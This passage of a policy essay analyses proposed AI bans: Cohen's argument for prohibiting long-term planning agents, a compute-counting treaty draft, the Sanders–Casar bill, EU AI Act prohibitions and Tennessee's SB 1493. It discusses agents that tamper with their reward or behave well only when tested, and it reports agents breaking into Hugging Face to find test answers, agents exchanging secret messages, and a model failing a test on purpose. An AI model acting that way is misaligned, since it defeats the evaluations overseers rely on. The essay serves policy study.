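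The rest of b is the cheaper or better service that customers would have had. It looks modest for now, because ordinary models with written reasoning are a close substitute and, if Pachocki's figure is right, even Astra uses recurrence sparingly. Almost no company would have to redesign anything under a cap on depth near the present level. Imposing the cap would be much harder once several companies had built their best models around deep recurrence, and by then regulators would also have less evidence they could read about what those models were doing.

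## Proposals to prohibit long-term planning agents and superintelligence

A cap on depth would still let a company build an agent of any ability, as long as the agent had to write out its longer reasoning. Some researchers would forbid the most capable agents, because they think no test could show that one was safe. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued for this in "Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 article in *Science*. Cohen, then a researcher at Berkeley, explained the reasoning that September in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

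### Why passing a test might mean nothing

Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent trained by reinforcement learning to be extremely good at earning reward. To earn as much as possible over many years, the agent must also avoid losing reward, which could happen if people switched it off or changed how they score it. If the agent could seize whatever delivers its reward and keep people away, it would expect more reward than it could get by doing its job.

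Cohen had developed a more careful version of this argument with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It assumes that the agent can figure out what is happening in the world at least as well as people can, that it gathers information whenever doing so is worth the effort, and that it can experiment with its own reward signal without giving up much. It also assumes that the agent has not ruled out tampering as a way to succeed, and that a takeover is possible.

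An inspector who wants to know whether an agent would take such an opportunity cannot safely offer it a real one. A staged opportunity works as a test only if the agent mistakes it for real. An agent that recognises the test has reason to behave well, because developers release only the agents that pass. Cohen accepts that staged tests could work for years and lead to hundreds of papers without showing how the first agent able to recognise them would behave.

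This claim goes further than the AuditBench results. If an auditor finds 58% of planted dispositions, a regulator can use that detection rate in the cost comparison. But if Cohen is right, a rate measured on weaker agents does not apply to stronger ones, and a careful regulator should assume that d is close to zero for the agents that could do the most harm.

Cohen concludes that governments should stop anyone from building agents that could escape human control until researchers can verify that the agents wouldn't. Some of the forbidden agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to make those or tell them from the others.

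### What the ban would cover

The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The ban would apply only to "dangerously capable" agents, meaning those whose developers used enough resources that the agent might have dangerous abilities. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that the only specific resource the article suggests measuring is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model.

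In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list the abilities an agent would need to escape, estimate how much training would produce them, and ban training above that amount. Cohen called the measure crude and did not specify the amount. To stop other countries from building such agents, the United States could restrict their access to the necessary hardware or sign treaties with them.

Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people, because a model that perfectly imitates someone's writing is not much better at pursuing a goal than that person was. The definition would also exclude agents with short horizons. Cohen once designed one that works in a sealed room and earns reward only until the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside. But such an agent couldn't deal with customers or markets minute by minute, so it would be poorly suited to most of what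 companies want agents to do.

### How well the argument fits today's agents

In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and some agents now behave roughly as the argument predicts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test instead of solving it. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, more than 1,000 agents were involved and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. However, the agents stood to gain only a better test score, which is far less than years of reward safe from human interference. One agent also wrote to the others, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", which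 would be unexpected from a pure reward maximiser.

The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. The *Science* paper warned about agents that hardly existed, and even *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, reported that people still beat Anthropic's Claude at software tasks needing more than a few hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A plan to take control of the world's infrastructure would presumably take much longer, and nobody has shown that a current agent could carry one out against human opposition.

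The premise about testing has also gained some support, since models now recognise many tests and don't always mention it. There is less evidence that they behave well in order to be released. The argument applies mainly to tests of behaviour. An inspector who could read a model's intentions from its internal numbers would not need to hide the test from it. Current tools can't do this reliably enough, but better ones might. The argument therefore supports a temporary ban, which is what Cohen proposes.

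On its wording alone, the definition probably covers products already on sale. It doesn't specify how long a long horizon is, and a company that uses reinforcement learning to train a coding agent on day-long projects has arguably designed it to prefer plans that work out over a day. The exemption for imitators no longer helps such a product much, so whether it is covered depends on the compute threshold, which the proposal leaves to regulators. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download in 2024, took about four times that much.

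The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has also urged governments to prohibit these agents until developers can prove them safe. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* defines them as systems that can carry out complex, multi-step strategies, guided partly by goals of their own that their creators cannot see. An ordinary coding agent meets the first part of this definition, and inspectors would have no reliable way to apply the second part because the goals are hidden.

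Osogami would regulate how long an agent acts without supervision, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. Much of an agent's skill comes from computation it does while working, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Under the simplest version of the proposal, once people know that agents can safely take 1,000 actions in a row, regulators let them take 1,001. The limit is easy to check because anyone can count actions, but an agent that was waiting to misbehave would behave perfectly for the first 1,000. Osogami notes that agents might do this. The limit could also restrict products now on sale, because a day's programming can take thousands of actions.

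More reliable planning is also much of what customers are paying for. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents handle long tasks, says better planning should make them more dependable, but warns that it may also help them pursue harmful long-term objectives and exploit their evaluators' blind spots. A ban on good long-term planning would therefore be too broad even if it were well drafted.

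### A treaty that counts calculations

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that shows how governments might enforce such a ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the number of calculations instead. They count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

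| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took three times as much, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by then. People could keep using those models, so the benefits lost to the ban would mostly be those of models that companies have not yet built. A technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

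To enforce the limits, governments would find and watch the chips. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at full capacity could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters in such facilities, and would look for hidden ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

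The draft also contains a presumption much like the one in Miranda. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector could measure. But it treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An inspector therefore has to prove only that the development was unauthorised and above the limits, just as under Miranda it is enough to show that the warning was missing.

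### Why the draft also bans research

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and fall below the reporting threshold a few months later. A single invention can also bring years' worth of savings at once. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

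The draft therefore forbids research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second category would presumably include methods for training one model across many small, scattered groups of chips, because inspectors look for large groups. Like the laboratories' rule against grading a model's reasoning, the second ban protects a means of detection.

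It would also be much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas on a whiteboard and run small experiments with little equipment. Scher and colleagues think that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could be enough, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also find evidence of forbidden research if a training run they had to approve used an unlisted technique, but someone who meant to break the treaty would not submit the technique for approval.

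Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until, among other things, researchers had been solving alignment problems successfully for years. They acknowledge that methods which work on models too weak to take over might fail on stronger ones, and that researchers would get only one chance to find out. Cohen's objection to testing raises the same problem, which could make a ban that everyone intended to be temporary very hard to end.

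Some of the draft's assumptions may also be out of date already. The researchers write that controls on training are enough only if nobody has yet trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI development. Once somebody has, inspectors must also control how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive. Leading laboratories already give their models a growing share of AI development work.

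### The Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

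OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if the model did qualify, the bill as first described would have banned it.

The definition had apparently become narrower by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes it as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need approval before release. People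 who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. The bill had no number when the sponsors unveiled it and has not become law. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

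The ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection seems fair, at least for deception. Researchers have caught many current models deceiving people, and the sponsors' announcement relied on agents that exchanged secret messages. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, but a prosecutor who read the list literally could apply it to most of the leading ones.

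### Bans defined by their result

The sponsors needed a list of precursors because a ban defined by a catastrophic result cannot be enforced until that result occurs. If superintelligence means AI that could destroy humanity, only the destruction of humanity would conclusively prove that a system qualifies. Ordinary law can tolerate vague categories because a court that misjudges one case does limited damage and can do better in the next. Regulators can also often wait for some harm before they act. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) mentions lawn darts, which an American safety agency banned in 1988 after they had killed a few people.

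Nuclear agreements avoid the difficulty by controlling things that inspectors can weigh and count. International inspectors, for example, treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity because someone might be able to make a bomb from it, and they don't have to prove that anyone intends to. So the controls cover a great deal of material that would never have gone into a weapon.

For AI, drafters could name prohibited abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers, acquiring money and computing power, or systematically deceiving people. These abilities are closely tied to the danger, but somebody has to test for them, and a model may fail the test on purpose, as Astra did when OpenAI ordered it to. Enforcing a ban on an ability therefore requires an outcome audit. Vague wording would also let a company's lawyers find designs that stay just within the law, as tax lawyers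 do.

An inspector can count training compute and chips before a model exists, without trusting anything the model does, but most of the models above a given limit may be harmless. Drafters can ban something close to the danger, which auditors might miss, or something easy to count, which also covers many safe models. Scher and colleagues chose the second and accepted that their ban would be too broad. The Sanders and Casar bill leans towards the first, at least in its list of precursors.

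The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* leaves this choice to governments, urging them to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It lists dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass manipulation, but doesn't say exactly what a developer would have to stop doing. In September President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, so the United States is very unlikely to join an agreement by that date.

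### What opponents say a ban would lose

Opponents first argue that a ban would delay or prevent the benefits of superintelligence. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that abundant superintelligence could radically improve every American's life and help with the world's most urgent problems. If it would have found cures years earlier than people, the ban would be responsible for the deaths of those whom the earlier cures would have saved.

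Exemptions for medicine would preserve some of the benefits that a ban would give up. Narrow systems already predict protein structures and detect cancers in images, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that they can outperform general systems at the tasks they are built for. But exempting narrow systems would do little to reassure someone who expects the biggest gains to come from a general system that could run a whole research programme by itself.

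Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt. If q, the probability of catastrophe, is 10%, a fully obeyed ban is better than no rule when the catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as a safe superintelligence would be good. If q is one in a thousand, it would have to be more than 999 times as bad. People who disagree about the ban may therefore agree about how bad extinction would be and differ mainly about q, which nobody can measure.

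The loss from a ban also depends on how long it lasts. A ban that ends once researchers can show that a system is safe only delays the benefits of superintelligence. Cohen and Scher both propose a ban of this kind, though it may be hard to lift. The Sanders and Casar bill would block the benefits even if someone solved the safety problem, unless a later Congress repealed it.

Another problem is that some developers would not obey a ban. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports a common worry that slowing American companies would give China an advantage, and Sexton considers a Chinese superintelligence riskier than an American one. The earlier comparison assumed that if half of a banned practice continued in secret, half of the harm would too, but a single superintelligence project might cause all of it. A ban that most developers obeyed could therefore only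 delay the disaster and leave superintelligence to be built by the developers who cared least about the rules.

Scher and colleagues largely accept this as an objection to a national ban. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the most advanced Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore propose a ban that covers every country, enforced by sanctions and, if those failed, by other, unspecified means of disrupting a project. Their model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has worked fairly well, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea, which signed and then left.

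Inspectors would have some advantages over an auditor looking for a hidden disposition in a finished model, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few manufacturers. Some company leaders have said that they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, also from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects others to slow down, but they suggest that the foreign-competition argument is mainly about verification. Someone who opposes a national ban because of foreign competition should be more willing to accept a treaty that inspectors could enforce.

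More efficient training is harder to deal with. If some research continues despite the ban, governments have to keep lowering the limits, and each reduction covers more harmless work. After a hundredfold improvement in efficiency, the approval threshold would have to fall from 10²² to 10²⁰ FLOP to keep covering equally capable models. Sixteen H100s can do that much computation in under two hours, so inspectors would have to approve student projects. CFG also expects its 10²⁵ threshold to need regular reductions as algorithms improve, but would raise it whenever models above it turned out to be safe. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

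## Prohibited practices in the EU AI Act and a Tennessee bill on training

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some AI practices by category. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and legislators added two bans to the original eight in 2026. Companies that break it face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

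The academic chapter *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes the approach as top-down because legislators judged the risk themselves instead of leaving others to judge it later in each case. Article 5 seems less purely prophylactic than this description suggests, because the European Commission writes in its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) that applying the article will require a case-by-case assessment. How much an authority has to assess varies a good deal between bans.

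| Banned practice | What an authority has to prove | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | A distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm | None listed |
| Exploiting age, disability or hardship | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | None listed |
| Social scoring | Bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or based on unrelated data | None listed |
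| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | That the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on facts |
| Building face-recognition databases | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV | None listed |
| Sorting people by biometric data | That the system infers race, politics, religion, sexuality or similar traits | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
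| Inferring emotions at work or school | Use in one of those places | Medical or safety reasons |
| Live biometric identification by police in public | Use for law enforcement, in real time, in a public place | Certain victims, threats and suspects, with prior approval |
| Sexual images of identifiable people without consent (2026) | That this is the system's purpose, or that it is foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate | Edits that expose nothing more |
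| Child sexual abuse material (2026) | The same | Some defences in national law |

Only the first two bans require proof of significant harm. The social scoring ban comes close to requiring it, because an authority has to decide whether the treatment that followed from a score was justified. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI EU Commission guidance* gives an example of a lawful score. An online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, provided the reward is fair and everyone else can still use the standard process.

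The ban on scraping faces is the closest Article 5 comes to regulating how a developer builds something. An inspector can check how the company collected its photographs without finding anyone the database has harmed. The ban on predicting crime looks easier to avoid because of the word "solely". A police force that adds a relevant fact and has an officer weigh it can argue that the ban no longer applies, even if the officer nearly always agrees with the software.

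### Capabilities, uses and outcomes

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) sorts 127 AI prohibitions by what they target. None of the jurisdictions, which include the EU, Brazil, Japan and Kenya, has a frontier AI developer.

A capability prohibition applies to what a system can do, however people use it, so somebody has to test the system before release. A use prohibition applies to a particular application or setting, and enforcing it means monitoring what people do. An outcome prohibition applies to a harmful result, whatever the designer intended, and enforcing it depends on incident reports and liability rules.

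The researchers counted 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes, and conclude from this that "enforcement waits on harm". That is a fair description of outcome prohibitions, but it seems too pessimistic about use prohibitions, because an inspector can act as soon as the forbidden use begins, just as police can act when a bar serves a twenty-year-old.

More worryingly, the survey found that 56% of the 127 prohibitions mention no way to detect a breach. Among those that do, only 14% name a monitor other than the regulated party. Absolute bans, the strictest rules, omit detection most often, with 27 of the 39 naming no means of it. The survey covers what the texts specify, and authorities may do more in practice. None of the prohibitions states the level of capability at which it takes effect, which a tester would need to know before failing a model.

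A ban on a training method, such as the laboratories' rule against grading a model's reasoning, does not obviously fit the scheme. An inspector enforcing such a ban has to examine the developer's code and records, because testing the finished model or watching its users would be little help.

### Proving that a machine manipulated someone

Article 5's ban on manipulation works mostly as an outcome prohibition. The European Commission sets out four conditions, and an authority must establish all of them. Someone must have marketed the system, put it into service or used it. The system must have deployed a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have seriously distorted someone's behaviour, or aimed to, so that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made. And the decision must have caused significant harm, or been reasonably likely to. A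 plausible causal chain must connect the technique to the harm.

If an AI shopping assistant talks a customer into an expensive loan, the authority must work out whether the customer would have taken the loan anyway, and whether the assistant used manipulation or lawful persuasion. American judges had much the same difficulty deciding whether confessions were voluntary before Miranda.

Borrowing from consumer law, the Commission accepts that an authority does not have to prove that a technique changed anyone's behaviour, only that it was likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the targeted group. The manipulation also does not have to be intentional. The Commission recognises that a model may learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because the people who rated its answers rewarded manipulative ones.

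Other passages narrow the ban. A chatbot that merely makes things up may fall outside it if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. The Commission also thinks authorities should interpret all of Article 5 narrowly, because violating it interferes most with other people's freedom and leads to the largest fines.

One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a hidden disposition, in which a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops misbehaving until the evaluation ends, and then resumes. As support, the guidelines cite a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, the field in which Ofria's organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during tests. The Commission considers such behaviour particularly dangerous and thinks the ban may cover it if significant harm is reasonably likely.

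But an authority would first have to catch the system misbehaving outside a test or find the disposition in its internal activity, which current tools can rarely do. Miranda gave courts an easier question than whether a confession was voluntary, but Article 5 still requires authorities to decide whether a system manipulated people. In the study of hidden intentions described earlier, AI judges often missed blatant manipulation or reported it where there was none, and the use of a manipulative technique is only one of the four conditions an authority must establish.

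### Emotions at work and school

The ban on inferring emotions at work and school avoids most of these problems. An employer breaks it as soon as they run software that scores employees' moods from their voices, even if nobody shows that an employee suffered or that the scores were wrong. This makes the ban truly preventive, and it also covers an employer who would use the scores only to give unhappy staff lighter shifts, unless that counts as a medical or safety reason.

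The Act bans particular uses, not the capability itself. The same software used on shoppers is allowed but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties about data, transparency and human oversight. The maker of a general-purpose model that can detect anger in a voice may not know where its customers use it. The Commission suggests that the maker exclude the forbidden uses in its terms and expects it to act if it learns of a breach, but doesn't want it to monitor everything its customers do.

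Compliance with a ban on the capability would be simpler to test, but such a ban might well forbid most models that can hold a spoken conversation. Banning only the use loses much less, because managers can still find out how their staff feel by asking them.

Inspectors do have to find the software. Anyone may complain to the national authority, but an employee whose calls are already recorded may not know what else analyses them. Purchase records would often reveal the software. Checking them is ordinary workplace inspection, and much easier than establishing whether a conversation distorted somebody's judgement.

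### The bans added in 2026

Early in 2026, people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to make thousands of nude images of real people, including children. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. As Tech Policy Press explains in *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, that law covers online platforms and search engines but may not cover separate "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people look nude.

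National governments and the European Parliament therefore added a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal had not included one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Legislators adopted the package on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The new bans took effect on 2 December.

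Under the amended Act, which Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks the new rules if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden images. A provider also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A person or business using the system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

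An inspector may need only the advertisement to establish that an app sold to undress people is prohibited. Inspecting a general image generator means checking whether it can produce the banned images and then judging its safeguards. This is an outcome audit, even though the rule appears in a list of prohibitions. The audit should work fairly well, because the auditor knows what to ask for and can recognise the result.

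Undetectability therefore does little to justify the new bans. A better justification is that the harm is so hard to undo, since nobody can reliably recall an image once it has spread. The bans should also prevent little of value. An app designed to undress people in images without their consent has no obvious legitimate use, and the rule on images of adults exempts edits that do not expose more of the body, such as brightening a beach photograph.

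Even supporters had reservations. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the plan but warned that careless drafting could also ban legitimate uses. The digital-rights network EDRi complained in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans through when the Act already had a procedure for revising the list. It also pointed out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Finland objected that adding prohibitions to the package made the law less predictable.

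Companies also had to comply before they had final guidance. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The fines may be weakest against small businesses, where they matter most. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000, because small firms face the lower of the two limits. If it makes €500,000 a year from the app, it would still be profitable even if it were sure to be fined. An authority would have to force the app off the market to stop it.

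### Enforcement so far

Authorities gained the power to enforce the original bans on 2 August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the bans took effect, reports that no enforcement action had been announced by then. It describes responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities enforcing different bans within a single country.

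That silence may mean that companies have dropped the forbidden practices, or that they have continued them unnoticed. Nobody knows the share of the conduct that continues in secret (s in the cost comparison), and regulators won't learn it unless they investigate.

In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the nudification ban, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The deadline for choosing authorities had passed almost sixteen months earlier. Belgium had chosen a sector-based system and set aside money for its telecommunications regulator to play the central role, but its parliament had not scheduled a vote on the necessary law.

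### Tennessee's felony for training

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), which Senator Becky Massey introduced in December 2025, would have made it a crime to "knowingly train artificial intelligence" to do any of eight things. These included encouraging suicide, encouraging homicide, posing as a licensed health professional, and urging people to cut themselves off from family and friends or hand over financial details.

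The rest were much broader. They included training a model to "provide emotional support", to act as a companion, to behave so that a person would feel they could become friends with it, or to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms". Any of these would have been a Class A felony, the state's most serious class. Anyone harmed could also have sued for their actual losses or a flat $150,000, plus punitive damages, and a court could have ordered the developer to shut the system down until it fixed the problem.

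National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that ordinary chatbots are meant to simulate human conversation. The bill's clause on voices would have covered the voice modes that millions of people use every day. According to the article, developers probably could not teach a model to talk naturally while leaving out companionship and advice. Because companies train one model for the whole country, Tennessee's rule might have changed or removed products elsewhere too.

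The article is hostile to the bill, but the bill's wording supports the article's main complaint. The drafters seem to have foreseen part of the problem, since they excluded customer-service bots, some video-game characters and smart speakers from their definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot". But the offence was training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined far more broadly, so on a literal reading the exclusions would have protected nobody.

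The word "knowingly" makes the breadth even stranger. No developer is likely to deliberately train a chatbot to encourage suicide. A model might learn to do so because users rate agreeable answers highly, and the developer might find out only from a complaint. The clause aimed at the worst harm would therefore have applied to almost no one. Every company that trains a chatbot to sound friendly, though, knows it is doing so.

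The state's researchers described the bill slightly differently, saying it covered anyone who knowingly trained an AI "in such a way as might cause" certain harms. On that reading, the suicide clause would apply to many more developers, who could hardly know in advance whether they were committing a felony.

### What became of the bill

Legislators withdrew several amendments, and on 23 April 2026 both chambers approved a version that replaced the proposed crime with a study. The House passed it 88 to 0 and the Senate accepted the House's wording 26 to 4, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The governor signed it on 22 May. The law requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, to report on AI by 31 January 2027.

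TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) aims to establish how large the risks are, how they arise and which remedies would work. It is sensible to learn this before creating a felony. A companion bill, which would have kept chatbots that could encourage self-harm or crime away from minors, also became a study. In Schwab's terms it was closer to a capability prohibition, and a tester could have checked a chatbot against it without asking what the developer knew. A third bill, which would have required developers to write safety plans and report incidents, did not pass.

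### Harms that leave a transcript

The argument that audits can't detect the harm does not support most of what SB 1493 covered. When a chatbot encourages someone to kill themselves, the messages usually remain on a phone or a company's servers. Families have read them, and the National Law Review article reported at least six lawsuits involving minors. Testers can also pose as suicidal users before a model's release. They know what to look for, though they may miss failures that appear only after weeks of conversation.

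It is even easier to establish whether a chatbot simulates a person, since anyone can talk to it and find out. But simulation isn't a harm in itself. The best defence of the clause is that it bans something easy to observe in order to prevent gradual emotional dependence, which is harder to detect. Each message may look fine, and neither the user nor the company may be able to say when comfort became a problem. Miranda and the drinking age also use easily checked rules to prevent harms that are harder to detect.

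The drawback is that the clause would take away a source of support that many teenagers use. TACIR cites a RAND study in which about one in eight American teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice. The National Law Review article says that 72% have used AI companions at least once. That figure probably includes ordinary chatbots, because the Pew survey that TACIR cites found that only about two thirds used AI at all. Some of these teenagers would be better off talking to a friend or a therapist, but not all of them have one available.

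An overly broad ban may still be justified, because the harm can be a death. Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion chatbot is worth $100 a year to a typical user, that one user in 100,000 dies because of it each year, and that society values preventing a death at $10 million. A ban would then lose about $100 of value per user each year, and having no rule would lose about the same amount through deaths. An audit that prevented half of the deaths and wrongly blocked 5% of harmless use would lose $55 per user plus the cost of the audit, so it would be better than a ban if it cost less than about $45 per user. An audit that good seems achievable for harms that leave a transcript.

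Legislators who want a preventive rule on training could ban a practice that an inspector would find in the developer's records, such as rewarding a model for keeping people talking. Such a ban might also forbid some harmless training, and nobody has shown how much dependence it would prevent, but it would address a possible cause. SB 1493 instead covered training intended to produce certain behaviour, and developers do not intend the worst of that behaviour.

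### One companion app under both laws

Suppose a company advertises an app as a loyal friend for lonely people, and the app begins telling users that their real friends do not understand them. Under Article 5, an authority would have to show that the app used a manipulative technique or exploited a vulnerability, that this distorted what users did, and that significant harm followed or was likely. The authority might spend months on expert evidence and still lose. Under SB 1493 as introduced, a prosecutor could have begun with the advertisement, because the bill would have made training a companion a crime in itself.

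The prosecutor would have had just as strong a case against a gentle, well-run version of the app that told users to phone their friends, but the European authority would have had none. In this example, a violation of the EU's narrow rule is hard to prove. A violation of Tennessee's would have been easy to prove, but that rule would have been very broad.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 1493 is very clear. The AI Act does not define a manipulative technique, though the Commission's guidelines give companies pages of examples. SB 1493 had no such guidance, and whether a user "would feel" that friendship was possible depends on the user. Vagueness is also more troubling when the penalty is prison, because a careful developer will avoid anything the text might cover and so give up even more harmless conduct than it forbids.

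The one chatbot law that Tennessee passed in 2026 is more like the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work. It forbids a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as a qualified mental health professional. An investigator can check that in minutes, and users lose little, because the chatbot can still offer sympathy without claiming a licence. But LexBlog reports that Senator Bo Watson worried at a hearing about the phrase "develops or deploys", which might make the developer of a general-purpose model liable when someone else uses the model to build a chatbot that poses as a therapist.

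## US bills that decide who must prove a model safe or dangerous

Under the EU's prohibitions and Tennessee's abandoned felony proposal, the authorities would have to prove that a developer did something wrong. A legislature can instead forbid releasing a model until somebody shows that it is safe. This is milder than a ban, because a company may sell any model shown to be safe, but stricter than most audits, because the company may not sell a model if the evidence is inconclusive.

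The burden of proof is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary trial, the burden matters mainly when the evidence is almost evenly balanced. When the dispute is over whether a model has a hidden disposition, there may be almost no evidence either way, so whoever bears the burden will usually lose.

Suppose 2% of new models of some type are dangerous, and auditors catch half of those and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. In the notation of the cost comparison, the probability that a model is dangerous after it has passed is

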